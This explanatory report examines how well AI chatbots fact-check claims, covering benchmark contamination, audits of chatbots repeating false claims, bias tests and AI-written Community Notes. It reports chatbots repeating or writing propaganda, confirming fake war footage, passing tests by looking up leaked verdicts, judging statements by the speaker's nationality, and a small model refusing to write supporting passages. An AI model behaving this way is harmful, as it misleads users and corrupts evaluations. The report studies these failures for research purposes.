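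Any claim is harder to check without names, so the test was repeated with GPT-2 XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before almost all the events in question. Without names, GPT-2 XL's answers shifted towards "true", while Qwen's shifted towards "false", which suggests that Qwen had been recalling outcomes. GPT-2 XL is a weak comparison, though, because it did worse than a checker that called every claim false would have done. The ordinary accuracy score would have hidden Qwen's shift, because most of the claims were false and its score fell by only three points.

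Leakage can also happen during search, when a model finds pages published after the claim. When Lu and Setiawan limited Qwen to pages they could date to before the claim, it was right 78.2 percent of the time, against 84.4 percent with all the pages. Some of that gap comes from missing evidence, since they found no such page for 54 percent of the claims. For claims with earlier evidence, later pages raised accuracy by 3.1 points. In a second collection, where most of the evidence predated the claims, later pages did not raise accuracy.

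The damage is much greater when a page contains the reference verdict. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this "explicit answer leakage" and treats affected tests as invalid, because the model only has to look up the answer. GPT-4o's links to PolitiFact are a clear example. To prevent such leakage, *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition* (2025) removed results from more than 150 fact-checking sites and limited searches to pages from before the claim. Lu and Setiawan point out that search engines' date filters still let some later pages through.

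Even when tested on new claims, models can already know much of the evidence. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with web search, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 901 claims from the last three months of 2025. Each model first wrote a fact-check of each claim from memory. If this contained much of the evidence in the professional article, the claim counted as contaminated for that model. Between 17 and 29 percent of the claims were contaminated, and macro F1 was up to 11.34 points higher on those than on the rest.

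The claims were then narrowed to the 154 that no model could explain from memory. Each was labelled "supported", "refuted" or "not enough evidence". Of the six models, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with a macro F1 of 0.56, and GPT-4o mini came last with 0.39. Answering "refuted" every time would have got 68 percent of these claims right, more than any of the models did, but with a macro F1 of only 0.27.

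Those results are poor, but "contaminated" is a harsh word for some of the claims He and colleagues removed. One was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can reject it by knowing his year of birth and the minimum age for senators, and a good human checker would use the same facts. Removing such claims leaves an unusually hard set, so the scores measure how models perform when background knowledge is not enough and are a weaker guide to performance on everyday claims.

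Current models do far better when the task is to validate scientific claims in a formal competition. *SciTrue* (2026) combined several models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, and scored 96.2 out of 100 on pairs of such claims. The team had to correct for another leak, because the order in which the organisers had released the claims gave away the labels. Together with the results of He and colleagues, this suggests that for the newest models the hard part of checking a recent political claim is finding the evidence, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to establish this.

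### Putting known falsehoods to chatbots

In January 2026, NewsGuard asked 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Grok, Claude and Gemini, about ten provably false claims that were spreading online. The chatbots repeated the claims more than 28 percent of the time, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

Ten claims is a small sample. If all 11 chatbots had repeated one more of them, the rate would have risen by ten points. In an earlier round, in June 2025, Talbot and Olson (2025), in *AI False Claims Monitor*, counted 94 false answers and 38 non-answers among 330, a combined fail rate of 40 percent. A month later it was 25 percent (NewsGuard, *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor*, 2025). Chatbots are unlikely to improve that much in a month. NewsGuard's *June 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) attributes the high June figure to a surge of breaking news, including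 the outbreak of war between Israel and Iran.

Averages also hide large differences between products. Euronews (2025) reported that in NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, 10 percent of Claude's answers and 17 percent of Gemini's contained a falsehood, compared with 40 percent of ChatGPT's. Perplexity's share rose from zero in 2024 to 46 percent. The audit covered only 30 answers per chatbot (330 across 11 chatbots), so a few different answers could change the ranking.

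In August 2026, NPR published a more transparent test that it ran with NewsGuard. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. For instance, after Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery, Kremlin-aligned outlets blamed Ukraine, so the testers asked why Ukraine had bombed it. All six chatbots rejected the premise. Across the 30 questions, they debunked the false story about three quarters of the time, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*.

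NPR counted an answer as a debunk only if it corrected the falsehood at the start, analysed the claim or its sources accurately, and reached the right conclusion. Mixed answers counted as failures. Asked about Ukrainian soldiers supposedly staying illegally in France, Meta AI attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. A reader who stopped early would have believed the story, so NPR's strictness seems right to me for busy readers. Google's objection that many "failed" answers contained useful context and links is weak in such cases.

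The same test included ordinary search engines, which most audits leave out. Chatbots left a falsehood completely unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above those results did so more often, and most of Bing's failed to debunk the story. Although the chatbots had a failure rate of one in four, they did better on these stories than the search results many people would otherwise have used.

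Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, published a less formal analysis the same month. Over five months, it recorded 39 major errors in chatbots' answers about fake content and false claims that were circulating. One model mistook an AI-generated image of a Ryanair window for a real photograph. Some answers improved after Full Fact published its own check, but others were still wrong. Full Fact reported a count of errors, which can't be compared with the percentages from the other audits. Its analysis is more useful as evidence of the kinds of mistakes chatbots still make.

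### War footage

Those mistakes are often about images and appear quickly in wartime. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, someone posted an AI-generated video that supposedly showed a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv, and it drew more than 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok about the video 353 times, and DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* compared its 312 replies. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31 percent of the replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage in Tel Aviv. Others placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some cited place names that did not appear in the video.

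Grok sometimes confirmed and denied the damage within the same minute. Testers and users can't detect this inconsistency if they ask each question only once.

Good sources can even make such errors worse. When Grok checked another fake video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, it found accurate reports of strikes from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN and concluded that the footage appeared real. The reports confirmed that there had been attacks, but they didn't verify the video. Full Fact found chatbots making a related mistake in 2026, when they said that videos of fires in other places showed Tel Aviv.

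A second and larger war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* examined Grok's replies that mentioned Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker that ASL19 works with. By the ceasefire on 8 April, Grok had cited Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. Many of these replies concerned a missile strike that killed 160 children and five staff at a school in Minab. Posts claimed that genuine footage of the school came from Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to Minab, and Grok repeated that finding. A checker that distrusts everything would have made matters worse by reinforcing the false claim that the footage was not from Minab.

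ASL19 also notes that Grok sometimes missed manipulated material. It gives no error rate, and these replies couldn't provide a fair one because they include only cases where Grok had found a professional's work. The airport video is more informative about such errors. Grok began citing the Community Note within about a minute of its first known appearance and used it 67 times to call the video inauthentic, but a few later replies still treated the footage as real.

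### Why the figures are so far apart

Results for chatbots, such as being right three quarters of the time in one test and scoring 0.26 in another, differ mostly because the tests measure different tasks. DeVerna and colleagues and AlDahoul and Zaki tested the same version of GPT-4o on PolitiFact claims, without search. It scored 0.26 in the first study, which used six labels, and at least 0.62 in the second, which used two. The measures aren't on the same scale, but the number of labels clearly matters a lot, especially as AlDahoul and Zaki left out the claims in the middle of PolitiFact's range.

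The audits by NewsGuard and NPR contain no true claims, so a chatbot that denied everything would get a perfect score. Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most true PolitiFact claims false when it answered from memory, would also score very well. Auditors could easily fix this by mixing in true claims that sound unlikely, such as one used by He et al., that an English town cancelled its New Year's fireworks to protect a walrus.

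The wording of the question matters too. Half of NPR's questions assumed the falsehood was true. NewsGuard's 2025 audits also included prompts from an imagined user who wanted to spread the claim. Writing propaganda on request is a serious fault, but it differs from failing to recognize it as false, and the audits count both in one percentage. Stanford researchers who tested six chatbots on emerging news also found "acute fragility under imperfect prompts" (Stanford HAI, *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI*, 2026).

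Some audits fail answers for reasons other than false statements. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a Forum AI study in which four chatbots "failed" on 90 percent of questions about elections. Nearly 36 percent of the answers contained a factual error. The other failures were for bias or choice of sources, which are much more open to argument.

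How recent a claim is probably matters most for ordinary users. A claim that PolitiFact checked in 2015 has an article, several follow-ups and perhaps a place in the training data, while a video from this morning has none of these. Morgan Wack, a researcher whom NPR interviewed, has found that chatbots err more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, a situation that propagandists can also create on purpose. People tend to ask about a rumour while it is spreading, so tests on old claims are likely to overstate the accuracy of the answers they will get.

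### How high a score could go

Even an excellent checker would not match PolitiFact every time. DeVerna and colleagues defined a half-true claim for the models as one that "leaves out important details" and a mostly false claim as one that "ignores critical facts". Two careful fact-checkers can easily disagree about whether an omission is important or critical. If they chose the same label for 80 percent of claims, a model as good as either of them would match PolitiFact's labels about 80 percent of the time, and it would be a mistake to count the other 20 percent as errors.

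To score much higher, the model would have to learn one organisation's habits or see its verdicts, which is another reason to read the scores of around 0.90 as copying. But even with the summaries as well, the search version of GPT-4o gave the "pants on fire" label to only 64 percent of the claims that had it. It called most of the rest false, a difference few readers would mind.

The limit also applies when researchers compare Grok's replies with verdicts from fact-checkers they hired, though it should matter less with two labels than with six. *SciTrue* attributes most of its system's remaining errors to the benchmark itself. Test builders could estimate the limit by having a second professional label a few hundred of the claims without seeing the first verdict. Without that estimate, it is hard to tell how much a model scoring 0.79 could still improve.

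### What an abstention should earn

A checker with too little evidence should say so, but many tests lower its score when it does. In DeVerna and colleagues' main score, an abstention lowers recall just as a wrong label does. They also examined abstentions separately, counting one as correct if the model had not received the summary matching the claim. Models usually abstained on fewer than 10 percent of claims, and often when they had the matching summary. Few claims lacked their summary, however, so this was a limited test.

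A scoring rule can show when a checker should answer and when it should abstain. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *c* points. A checker that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points from answering, so it should answer only when *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*). If there is no penalty for errors, the checker should always guess. If the penalty is 1 point, it should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and if the penalty is 3 points, more than 75 percent.

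Whether chatbots appear to be getting better or worse can depend on the choice of *c*. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* quotes NewsGuard's figures for August 2024 and August 2025. False answers rose from 18 to 35 percent, while refusals to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. The remaining answers were debunks, so debunks must have risen from 51 to 65 percent.

| Per 100 questions | August 2024 | August 2025 |
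|---|---|---|
| Debunks | 51 | 65 |
| No answer | 31 | 0 |
| False answers | 18 | 35 |
| Score if a false answer costs nothing | 51 | 65 |
| Score if it costs 1 point | 33 | 30 |
| Score if it costs 3 points | −3 | −40 |

NewsGuard correctly presented this as a near doubling of falsehoods. But the fail rate used in NewsGuard's July audit, which counts both false answers and non-answers, fell from 49 to 35 percent. If a correct answer earns one point and a non-answer earns none, the two years score equally when a false answer loses about 0.8 points. Most people would surely set a larger penalty for repeating a false rumour about a shooting or a war, and by that standard the chatbots were worse in 2025. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) notes that chatbots gained web access in the same year, so answering more often may not explain the whole change.

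Giving every abstention zero points is still too crude. During the 2025 war, a post claimed that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent and safe in Israel. DFRLab found that in more than 170 replies, Grok consistently said it could not verify this. That was the correct verdict on the evidence available and should earn the same full point as a correct "true" or "false". An abstention should earn nothing when the answer is easy to establish, as with the date of an election.

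To tell these cases apart, a test needs reference verdicts based on what a checker could have known on a given day. For the laboratory claim in April 2020, that verdict would be "not enough information", regardless of later findings. Few tests have such verdicts. Lu and Setiawan dated the evidence carefully but discarded the claims labelled "not enough evidence", and NewsGuard's audits use only claims it can prove false. He et al. do include the label, for 30 of their 154 hardest claims.

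Auditors can publish how often a chatbot answers and how often its answers are false, rather than a single number. In NewsGuard's August 2024 audit, chatbots answered 69 percent of the questions, and 26 percent of those answers were false. A year later they answered every question, and 35 percent of the answers were false.

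## Tests for political, source and language bias

A checker that is wrong about one claim in ten may spread its errors evenly, or it may make nearly all of them at the expense of one party or of people who don't write in English. Researchers can measure at least four kinds of bias:

- Error rates: the checker rejects true claims, or accepts false ones, more often when they favour one party.
- Sources: it takes most of its evidence from one side's outlets.
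- Standards of proof: it demands more evidence for a claim than for a matching claim about the other side, or by a different speaker.
- Languages and regions: it is less accurate in Hindi than in English, say, or about Kenya than about Canada.

A checker can have one of these biases without the others. DeVerna and colleagues found that OpenAI's search models cited left-leaning sources, but that doesn't establish that the models' verdicts erred in the same direction. *IssueBench* (2025) compared the stances in models' writing with those of American voters and found the models closer to Democrats than to Republicans on all but 3 of 20 issues. But a model can lean left on gun control and still report the number of shootings correctly.

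### The base-rate trap

Suppose a test contains 100 claims from party A, of which 60 are false, and 100 from party B, of which 40 are false. A perfect checker will label A's claims false 1.5 times as often as B's, and it could equalize the two rates only by mislabeling some claims. The table compares this checker with two imperfect ones.

| Checker | "False" verdicts, A / B | False claims accepted, A / B | True claims rejected, A / B |
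|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 60 / 40 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Errs on 10% of claims, whatever the party | 58 / 42 | 10% / 10% | 10% / 10% |
| Calls 50 claims false for each party | 50 / 50 | 17% / 0% | 0% / 17% |

The checker that gives each party 50 "false" verdicts is the only biased one, although it looks the fairest by verdict counts alone. It accepts ten of party A's false claims and rejects ten of party B's true ones, so every error helps A. To find this bias, a researcher has to compare the checker's verdicts on the two parties' true claims and, separately, on their false claims.

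Overall accuracy can also mislead. Some models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 when it answers from memory, err mostly by rejecting true claims. A checker that rejected 70 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, regardless of who made them, would be right about 66 of A's claims and 54 of B's. Its accuracy is lower for B, the more truthful party, because B makes more true claims, which the checker tends to reject.

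Tests should also compare how often a model abstains on claims that favour each party. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (Saju, Bleier and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o was the most accurate of five models on claims in several languages, but declined to classify 43 percent of them. If a model declined to classify most of the true claims that favoured one party, its error rates could look equal across parties even though those claims went unconfirmed.

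Detecting a small bias also takes many claims. If a checker accepts 10 percent of one party's false claims and 15 percent of the other's, a test needs nearly 700 false claims from each party for an 80 percent chance of finding the difference at the usual significance level.

### Claims about different parties

A test on German politics avoids the base-rate problem. *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) tested several models with loaded questions, which take something false for granted. Even when a GPT model had firm knowledge of the correct fact, it rejected only 56.94 percent of the false premises about the far-right party AfD, the highest rate for any party. The left-wing party Die Linke was next at 51.58 percent.

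The paper describes this as a notable political bias, but the numbers also fit its other explanation, that the model is better at rejecting falsehoods about parties with extreme positions. It is also unclear who benefits, since correcting a falsehood helps a party only if the falsehood was unflattering. Comparable questions with true premises would show whether the model also contradicts true statements about the AfD.

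The direction of a model's errors can change with the topic. In *A Multifaceted Analysis of Social Biases in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Mao and Cambria (2025) had four models label news articles as left, centre or right. On elections, all four made more errors towards the right than towards the left. On race, three of the four did the opposite. These labels describe an article's politics, not its truth. Base rates can also skew the error counts, because a collection with more left-wing articles gives even an unbiased model more chances to err towards the right.

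*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, write passages for and against claims as a first step in finding evidence. The model refused to write the supporting passage far more often than the critical one, including for claims about Trump. The final verdicts stayed stable even though the system retrieved quite different documents. Bias in one step doesn't always affect the verdict, so researchers have to measure bias in both.

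### Changing only the speaker

A swap test changes only the name attached to a text, so it can detect bias even when nobody knows whether the text is true. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 statements on 24 sensitive topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, one with no author given and nine with different authors, producing 192,000 ratings.

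With no author given, average agreement was above 90 percent. It fell in all four models when the supposed author was "a person from China". It fell most in the Chinese model, DeepSeek Reasoner, by about 6 points across all topics and 24 points on international politics. On international politics, it fell 14 points in Grok 2 and fewer than 3 in OpenAI's o3-mini. DeepSeek rated one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when it was attributed to "a person" and at zero when it was attributed to a person from China. Its explanation was that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle.

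DeepSeek was judging the author instead of the argument. But agreeing with an opinion about Taiwan is different from ruling on a factual claim, and a checker given evidence might do better.

*Beyond Western Politics* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) found a far larger partisan difference. The team, from the company Enkrypt AI, gave six models pairs of sentences that differed only in the party or leader named, and asked which was more plausible. When the sentences described something good, the models chose the Democratic Party 600 times and the Republican Party 48 times. When they described something bad, the models chose the Republicans 580 times and the Democrats 43 times. The pattern was not one-sided for India, where the models chose the governing BJP most often for both good and bad descriptions.

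The American ratios probably exaggerate the lean. A model that rates one sentence slightly more plausible may choose it every time, so a weak preference can produce the same ratio as a strong one. The models could refuse to choose, but rarely did. A fact-checker can do better by reporting that it has no evidence for either sentence.

Ordinary accuracy tests may conceal a similar problem. DeVerna and colleagues told the models who had made each PolitiFact claim, so a model could get some answers right by judging the politician. Rerunning the claims with the names swapped would show how often this happens. When evidence is thin, it is reasonable to be more doubtful of someone who has often been wrong, but once a document settles the question, the name should make no difference.

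### Languages and regions

Commercial chatbots can be much less accurate in one language than in another. In a February 2026 audit, Stanford HAI researchers asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day stories from six regional editions of the BBC. Average accuracy was 79.3 percent for the Hindi edition and between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for the other five.

The chatbots could read Hindi well enough, but their searches often missed the Hindi article and returned an English page on the same subject. When asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian, one chatbot answered 10 percent, a figure from an English-language industry site, while the BBC's Hindi article gave 7 percent. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more than any Hindi news outlet. All the questions came from servers in the United States, which may have made the searches favor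 English pages more.

AI systems can also choose different sources for reasons unrelated to language or politics. Grok 4 linked to the BBC in 28.5 percent of its answers, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet never did. The researchers attribute such gaps largely to the BBC's restrictions on AI companies, which some companies may follow more closely than others.

AI checkers are generally good at finding existing fact-checks, but *Investigating Language and Retrieval Bias in Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection* (2025) found that most models did worse at matching posts to fact-checks when the input was not in English.

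Gaps between languages remain even when researchers supply the evidence, so poor searches cannot fully explain them. Shah (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence*, gave two small models professional fact-checks after removing the sentences that revealed the verdict. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, correctly rejected 80 percent of the false claims in English, 25 percent in Greek and 18 percent in Romanian.

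Each language had its own claims, so some of that gap could arise because the claims in some languages were harder. But when Shah machine-translated the Greek and Romanian claims into English, the scores rose to 64 and 51 percent, which suggests that language accounts for much of the gap. The scores are a poor measure of how many false claims the model accepted as true, because an answer of "not enough evidence" also counted as an error.

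Lower accuracy does less harm if the model also becomes less confident. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measured accuracy and confidence in 25 models, using the same questions in English and 13 other languages. The questions covered many kinds of decisions, not just fact-checking. Accuracy outside English was 3.5 points lower on average, with the largest drops in Tamil (7.8 points) and Swahili (7.3), and confidence generally fell by less than accuracy. A rule that the model should answer only when it is, say, 75 percent sure will therefore let through more errors in Tamil than in English.

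Models also differ in how often they give a definite verdict and how often that verdict is right. *Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 5,000 claims, in 47 languages, that professional fact-checkers had rated true or false. On Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave a definite verdict 27 percent of the time and was right in 81 percent of those cases. The much smaller Llama-2 7B gave one 82 percent of the time and was right in 63 percent of those.

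| Per 100 Portuguese claims | GPT-4 | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 52 |
| Wrong | 5 | 30 |
| No definite verdict | 73 | 18 |

If abstentions score zero, GPT-4 leads when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.2 points. But Qazi and colleagues counted "probably false" as no verdict, so GPT-4 may have been more useful than the table suggests.

All nine models are now old, but cost is still a problem. The smallest models cost less than $0.10 per 1,000 claims, against $88.75 for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so a fact-checking organisation with little money is more likely to use a model that is confidently wrong. Most models also did worse on claims from the Global South than on those from the Global North. When they gave a definite verdict, five models, including o1-preview, were 6.2 to 12.1 percent less accurate on Global South claims. GPT-4o's drop of 3.9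 percent was not statistically significant.

### What the developers test

In late 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias. The Trump administration had introduced new procurement rules, and Fortune (2025) reported that complaints of bias had become a business risk for AI companies.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts, each asking for help on the same topic from opposing political perspectives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. The scores for even-handedness were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4. Anthropic also measured refusals and how often answers acknowledged opposing views.

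When GPT-5 graded a sample of the same answers, it agreed with Claude 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85 percent. Consistent grading is useful, but two models can make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

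OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models on about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics in five wordings each, from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased, based on whether they dismissed the user's view, inflamed it, stated political opinions as the model's own, covered only one side or refused without good reason. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30 percent lower than their predecessors'. Strongly charged liberal questions made the models' answers less neutral than strongly charged conservative ones did.

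OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. The rate among political answers would be higher, because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one answer in a thousand were political, 0.01 percent of all answers would equal a tenth of the political ones.

Neither Anthropic's test nor OpenAI's measures whether verdicts are true. A chatbot could calmly reject one party's true claims, mention the other view and lose few points. Anthropic's criterion may even penalise a model that describes the research behind two opposing positions for accurately presenting stronger evidence on one side. OpenAI's test marks down one-sided coverage only where several legitimate viewpoints exist, and the grader has to decide when that is the case. It also excludes web search, so it doesn't test how a model chooses sources.

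Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published before the American midterms, says that political answers should be accurate as well as balanced. An outside audit by Forum AI covers more of what a fact-checker needs. For *Introducing NewsBench*, experts judged 12,542 answers from four chatbots for factual errors, partisan lean and citations to foreign state-controlled outlets. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Grok did worst on elections, with a factual error in nearly 52 percent of its answers. To test for bias with such figures, the auditors would have to publish how many errors hurt each party.

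### Whose verdicts count as correct

Every error rate depends on someone's judgement of which claims were true. DeVerna and colleagues used only PolitiFact's judgements, and the results may not hold for other fact-checkers, according to Stanford's summary.

American conservatives have long argued that professional fact-checkers lean left, and some say chatbots reproduce the slant of the media they draw on. Fox News reported an example from the Media Research Center, a conservative advocacy group, in which ChatGPT denied in January 2026 that anyone named Charlie Kirk had ever been assassinated. Kirk had been killed the previous September, so this was a serious error. But training data from before the killing would explain it at least as well as political bias, and a single case can't show whether ChatGPT makes fewer such errors about people on the left.

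A stronger objection is that fact-checkers can judge every claim correctly and still distort a test by picking one party's most blatant falsehoods and the other's borderline ones. A model would then catch more of the first party's falsehoods because they were easier to detect. Comparing error rates among false claims would not remove this problem.

Defenders reply that independent checkers reach the same verdicts. In 2023, Sian Lee and colleagues reported that Snopes and PolitiFact outright conflicted on only one of the 749 claims both had checked, after allowing for small differences between their rating scales. In 2021, Jennifer Allen and colleagues found that the average ratings of small, politically balanced groups of ordinary people matched fact-checkers' ratings about as well as the fact-checkers' ratings matched one another. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking,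 found that raters' own politics had no overall effect on their judgements, although the party attached to a statement did.

The balanced groups are better evidence than agreement among professionals, who may share an outlook. *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order* (Asmolov, 2026) describes an extreme case in which Russia sponsors its own Global Fact-Checking Network and Russian AI models heavily censor the war in Ukraine. Agreement between the network and the models about the war would show only that the same government influences both. Still, the balanced groups don't fully resolve the critics' concerns, because Allen's team found that Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did.

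Researchers can compare models with one another instead of using an outside reference. *Beyond Benchmarks*, from the fact-checking company Lenz, had five leading models judge 1,000 user-submitted claims. When two models give opposite verdicts, at least one must be wrong, but comparing them can't reveal a slant that all five share.

A better test would supply documents that determine the right answer. Researchers could invent a state legislator who claims to have voted for higher teachers' pay, and give the AI system a voting record that confirms or contradicts the claim. They would run each case twice, once with a Democrat and once with a Republican, and compare the system's errors for the two parties on both true and false claims. Neither party's claims could be harder to check, because they would be identical.

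Researchers could use the same cases to measure a model's standard of proof. They would replace the voting record with a newspaper report, then with an anonymous blog post, and note when the model stops answering "true". If it answered "true" for a Democrat based on the newspaper report, but for a Republican only when given the voting record, that would show bias without relying on PolitiFact's verdicts. Both parties could inspect the cases in advance.

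However, tests that use invented legislators and supply the documents cannot detect bias that comes from a real legislator's reputation or from the system's search for sources, so testers would also need some real claims. Researchers chosen by each party could nominate these claims and keep those on which both sides accept the same answer, but this would exclude many of the claims over which people accuse fact-checkers of bias.

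## Field data on AI-written notes

On Community Notes, AI systems write notes on real claims, and people from both political camps rate them. Li and Bakker ran their own bot there, which published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts between November 2025 and January 2026. People wrote 1,332 notes on about half of the same posts, and the bot never saw these human notes. The two groups of notes received 108,169 ratings from 42,521 raters. X labelled the bot's notes as AI, so raters could tell which notes were AI-written.

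The bot used Grok to look for evidence and GPT-5-mini to decide whether to write a note. It skipped 29.0 percent of posts because they didn't seem to need a note, and 6.9 percent because it found too little evidence. Volunteers later wrote notes that X showed on 7.8 percent of the first group and 12.2 percent of the second, so the bot rarely skipped a post that raters wanted corrected. It was weaker on sport, where someone else wrote a note on 94 percent of the posts it skipped for lack of evidence.

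### Which notes raters preferred

In the simplest comparison, X showed 18.0 percent of the human notes and 13.1 percent of the bot's. But raters also gave 4.1 percent of the human notes the status Not Helpful, compared with 1.1 percent of the bot's.

The bot was at a disadvantage, however, because X gave AI writers a post only after enough users had flagged it, while people could write a note at once. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, two thirds of the human notes came first. Human notes received a median of 51 ratings and the bot's notes 22, and the scoring rule keeps scores low for notes with few ratings.

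Li and Bakker dealt with this in two ways. Their main analysis ignores whether X showed a note and predicts each rating on the scale from 0 to 1. It allows for some raters being more lenient and some notes better liked. The estimated lead of AI notes over human ones depends on the rater's factor, which is negative on the left and positive on the right:

> AI lead = 0.104 − 0.087 × factor − 0.190 × factor²

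For a rater in the centre, the bot's notes lead human notes by about ten points out of a hundred. The lead is still about ten points at a factor of −0.5, but only one point at +0.5. The formula predicts that raters will prefer human notes beyond about +0.55 on the right, but not until about −1 on the left. The simple averages also show a smaller lead among right-leaning raters, though as a group they still favoured the bot's notes.

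| Raters | Helpful ratings, AI / human notes | Not Helpful ratings, AI / human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% / 68.1% | 18.0% / 28.7% |
| Neutral | 89.6% / 76.8% | 7.6% / 18.4% |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% / 67.5% | 23.7% / 28.6% |

The bot's sources may explain some of this. It was instructed to use outlets from across the political spectrum, but it cited Reuters, the BBC and Snopes far more than people did. People most often linked to other posts on X. Li and Bakker did not test whether right-leaning raters were reacting to those outlets.

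The lead also shrinks when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71.0 percent of 21,978 such comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating. The AI note was rated higher in 15.8 percent and the human note in 13.2 percent. These comparisons hold the post and the rater constant, so they probably show how much people prefer the bot's notes better than the ten-point figure does.

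The second analysis recalculates each note's score using only raters who had judged every note on the post. The bot's notes averaged 0.21 and the human ones 0.18. Both figures are far below the 0.40 a note needs to pass, partly because this method leaves only about eight ratings per note. The bot's lead in score was statistically significant, but its lead in notes that would have passed was not.

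Li and Bakker also compared bot and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. X showed 21.6 percent of the bot's notes and 22.8 percent of the human notes, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the figures were 27.9 percent for the bot and 27.0 percent for humans. This last comparison is flawed because requiring 30 ratings partly selects for notes that X showed. Of the bot's shown notes, 90 percent had at least 30 ratings, compared with 42 percent of all its notes.

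Once the researchers correct for timing, the human lead in shown notes disappears, but the AI has no clear lead either. In most of the checks, raters still rejected fewer of the bot's notes. The reasons they ticked may explain this, since they were less likely to call the bot's notes argumentative or biased (15.4 percent against 22.3) and more likely to praise the sources (58.2 against 51.2). But they were also much more likely to say the bot's note wasn't needed. The bot did best on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources are plentiful, and had no significant lead on posts about AI-generated content.

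### From 14 to 52 percent of shown notes

Other counts of AI notes give very different pictures of how common and how successful they are.

| Source | Period | Writers counted | Share of all notes written | Share of shown notes | How often X showed their notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Bakker | November 2025 to January 2026 | One research bot | – | – | 13.1% |
| R Street | September 2025 to March 2026 | 24 AI accounts | 7.4% | 13.9% | 18.0% |
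| Indicator | First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight AI accounts | – | 50.3% | – |
| Miller and colleagues | 2 to 29 June 2026 | Community Writer only | 41% | 52% | 7.9% to 10.5% of posts, depending on the feed |

The shares differ mainly because AI writing grew fast. R Street counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February, so its average includes months with hardly any. It expected AI to write 10 to 20 percent of all notes by mid-2026, but by June the Community Writer alone was writing 41 percent.

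How often X shows a note depends heavily on which post the note is about. R Street found that X showed 18.0 percent of AI notes and 8.9 percent of human notes, and treats the gap as evidence that the AI notes are better. But on the posts that Li and Bakker's bot chose, X also showed 18.0 percent of the human notes. Users had already flagged those posts, whereas volunteers can write about any post, including ones hardly anyone sees. Much of the gap R Street found therefore probably comes from which posts the AI writers work on.

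The same reasoning helps explain the Community Writer's lower rate. It takes many of its posts from the largest feeds, where fewer people have asked for a note, while other AI writers submit 64 percent of their notes on posts from the smallest feed. Miller and colleagues also recorded outcomes on 30 June, when some of the notes were only a day old. The Community Writer wrote 41 percent of that month's notes and 52 percent of those that appeared, so its notes were about 1.6 times as likely to appear as those of all other writers combined.

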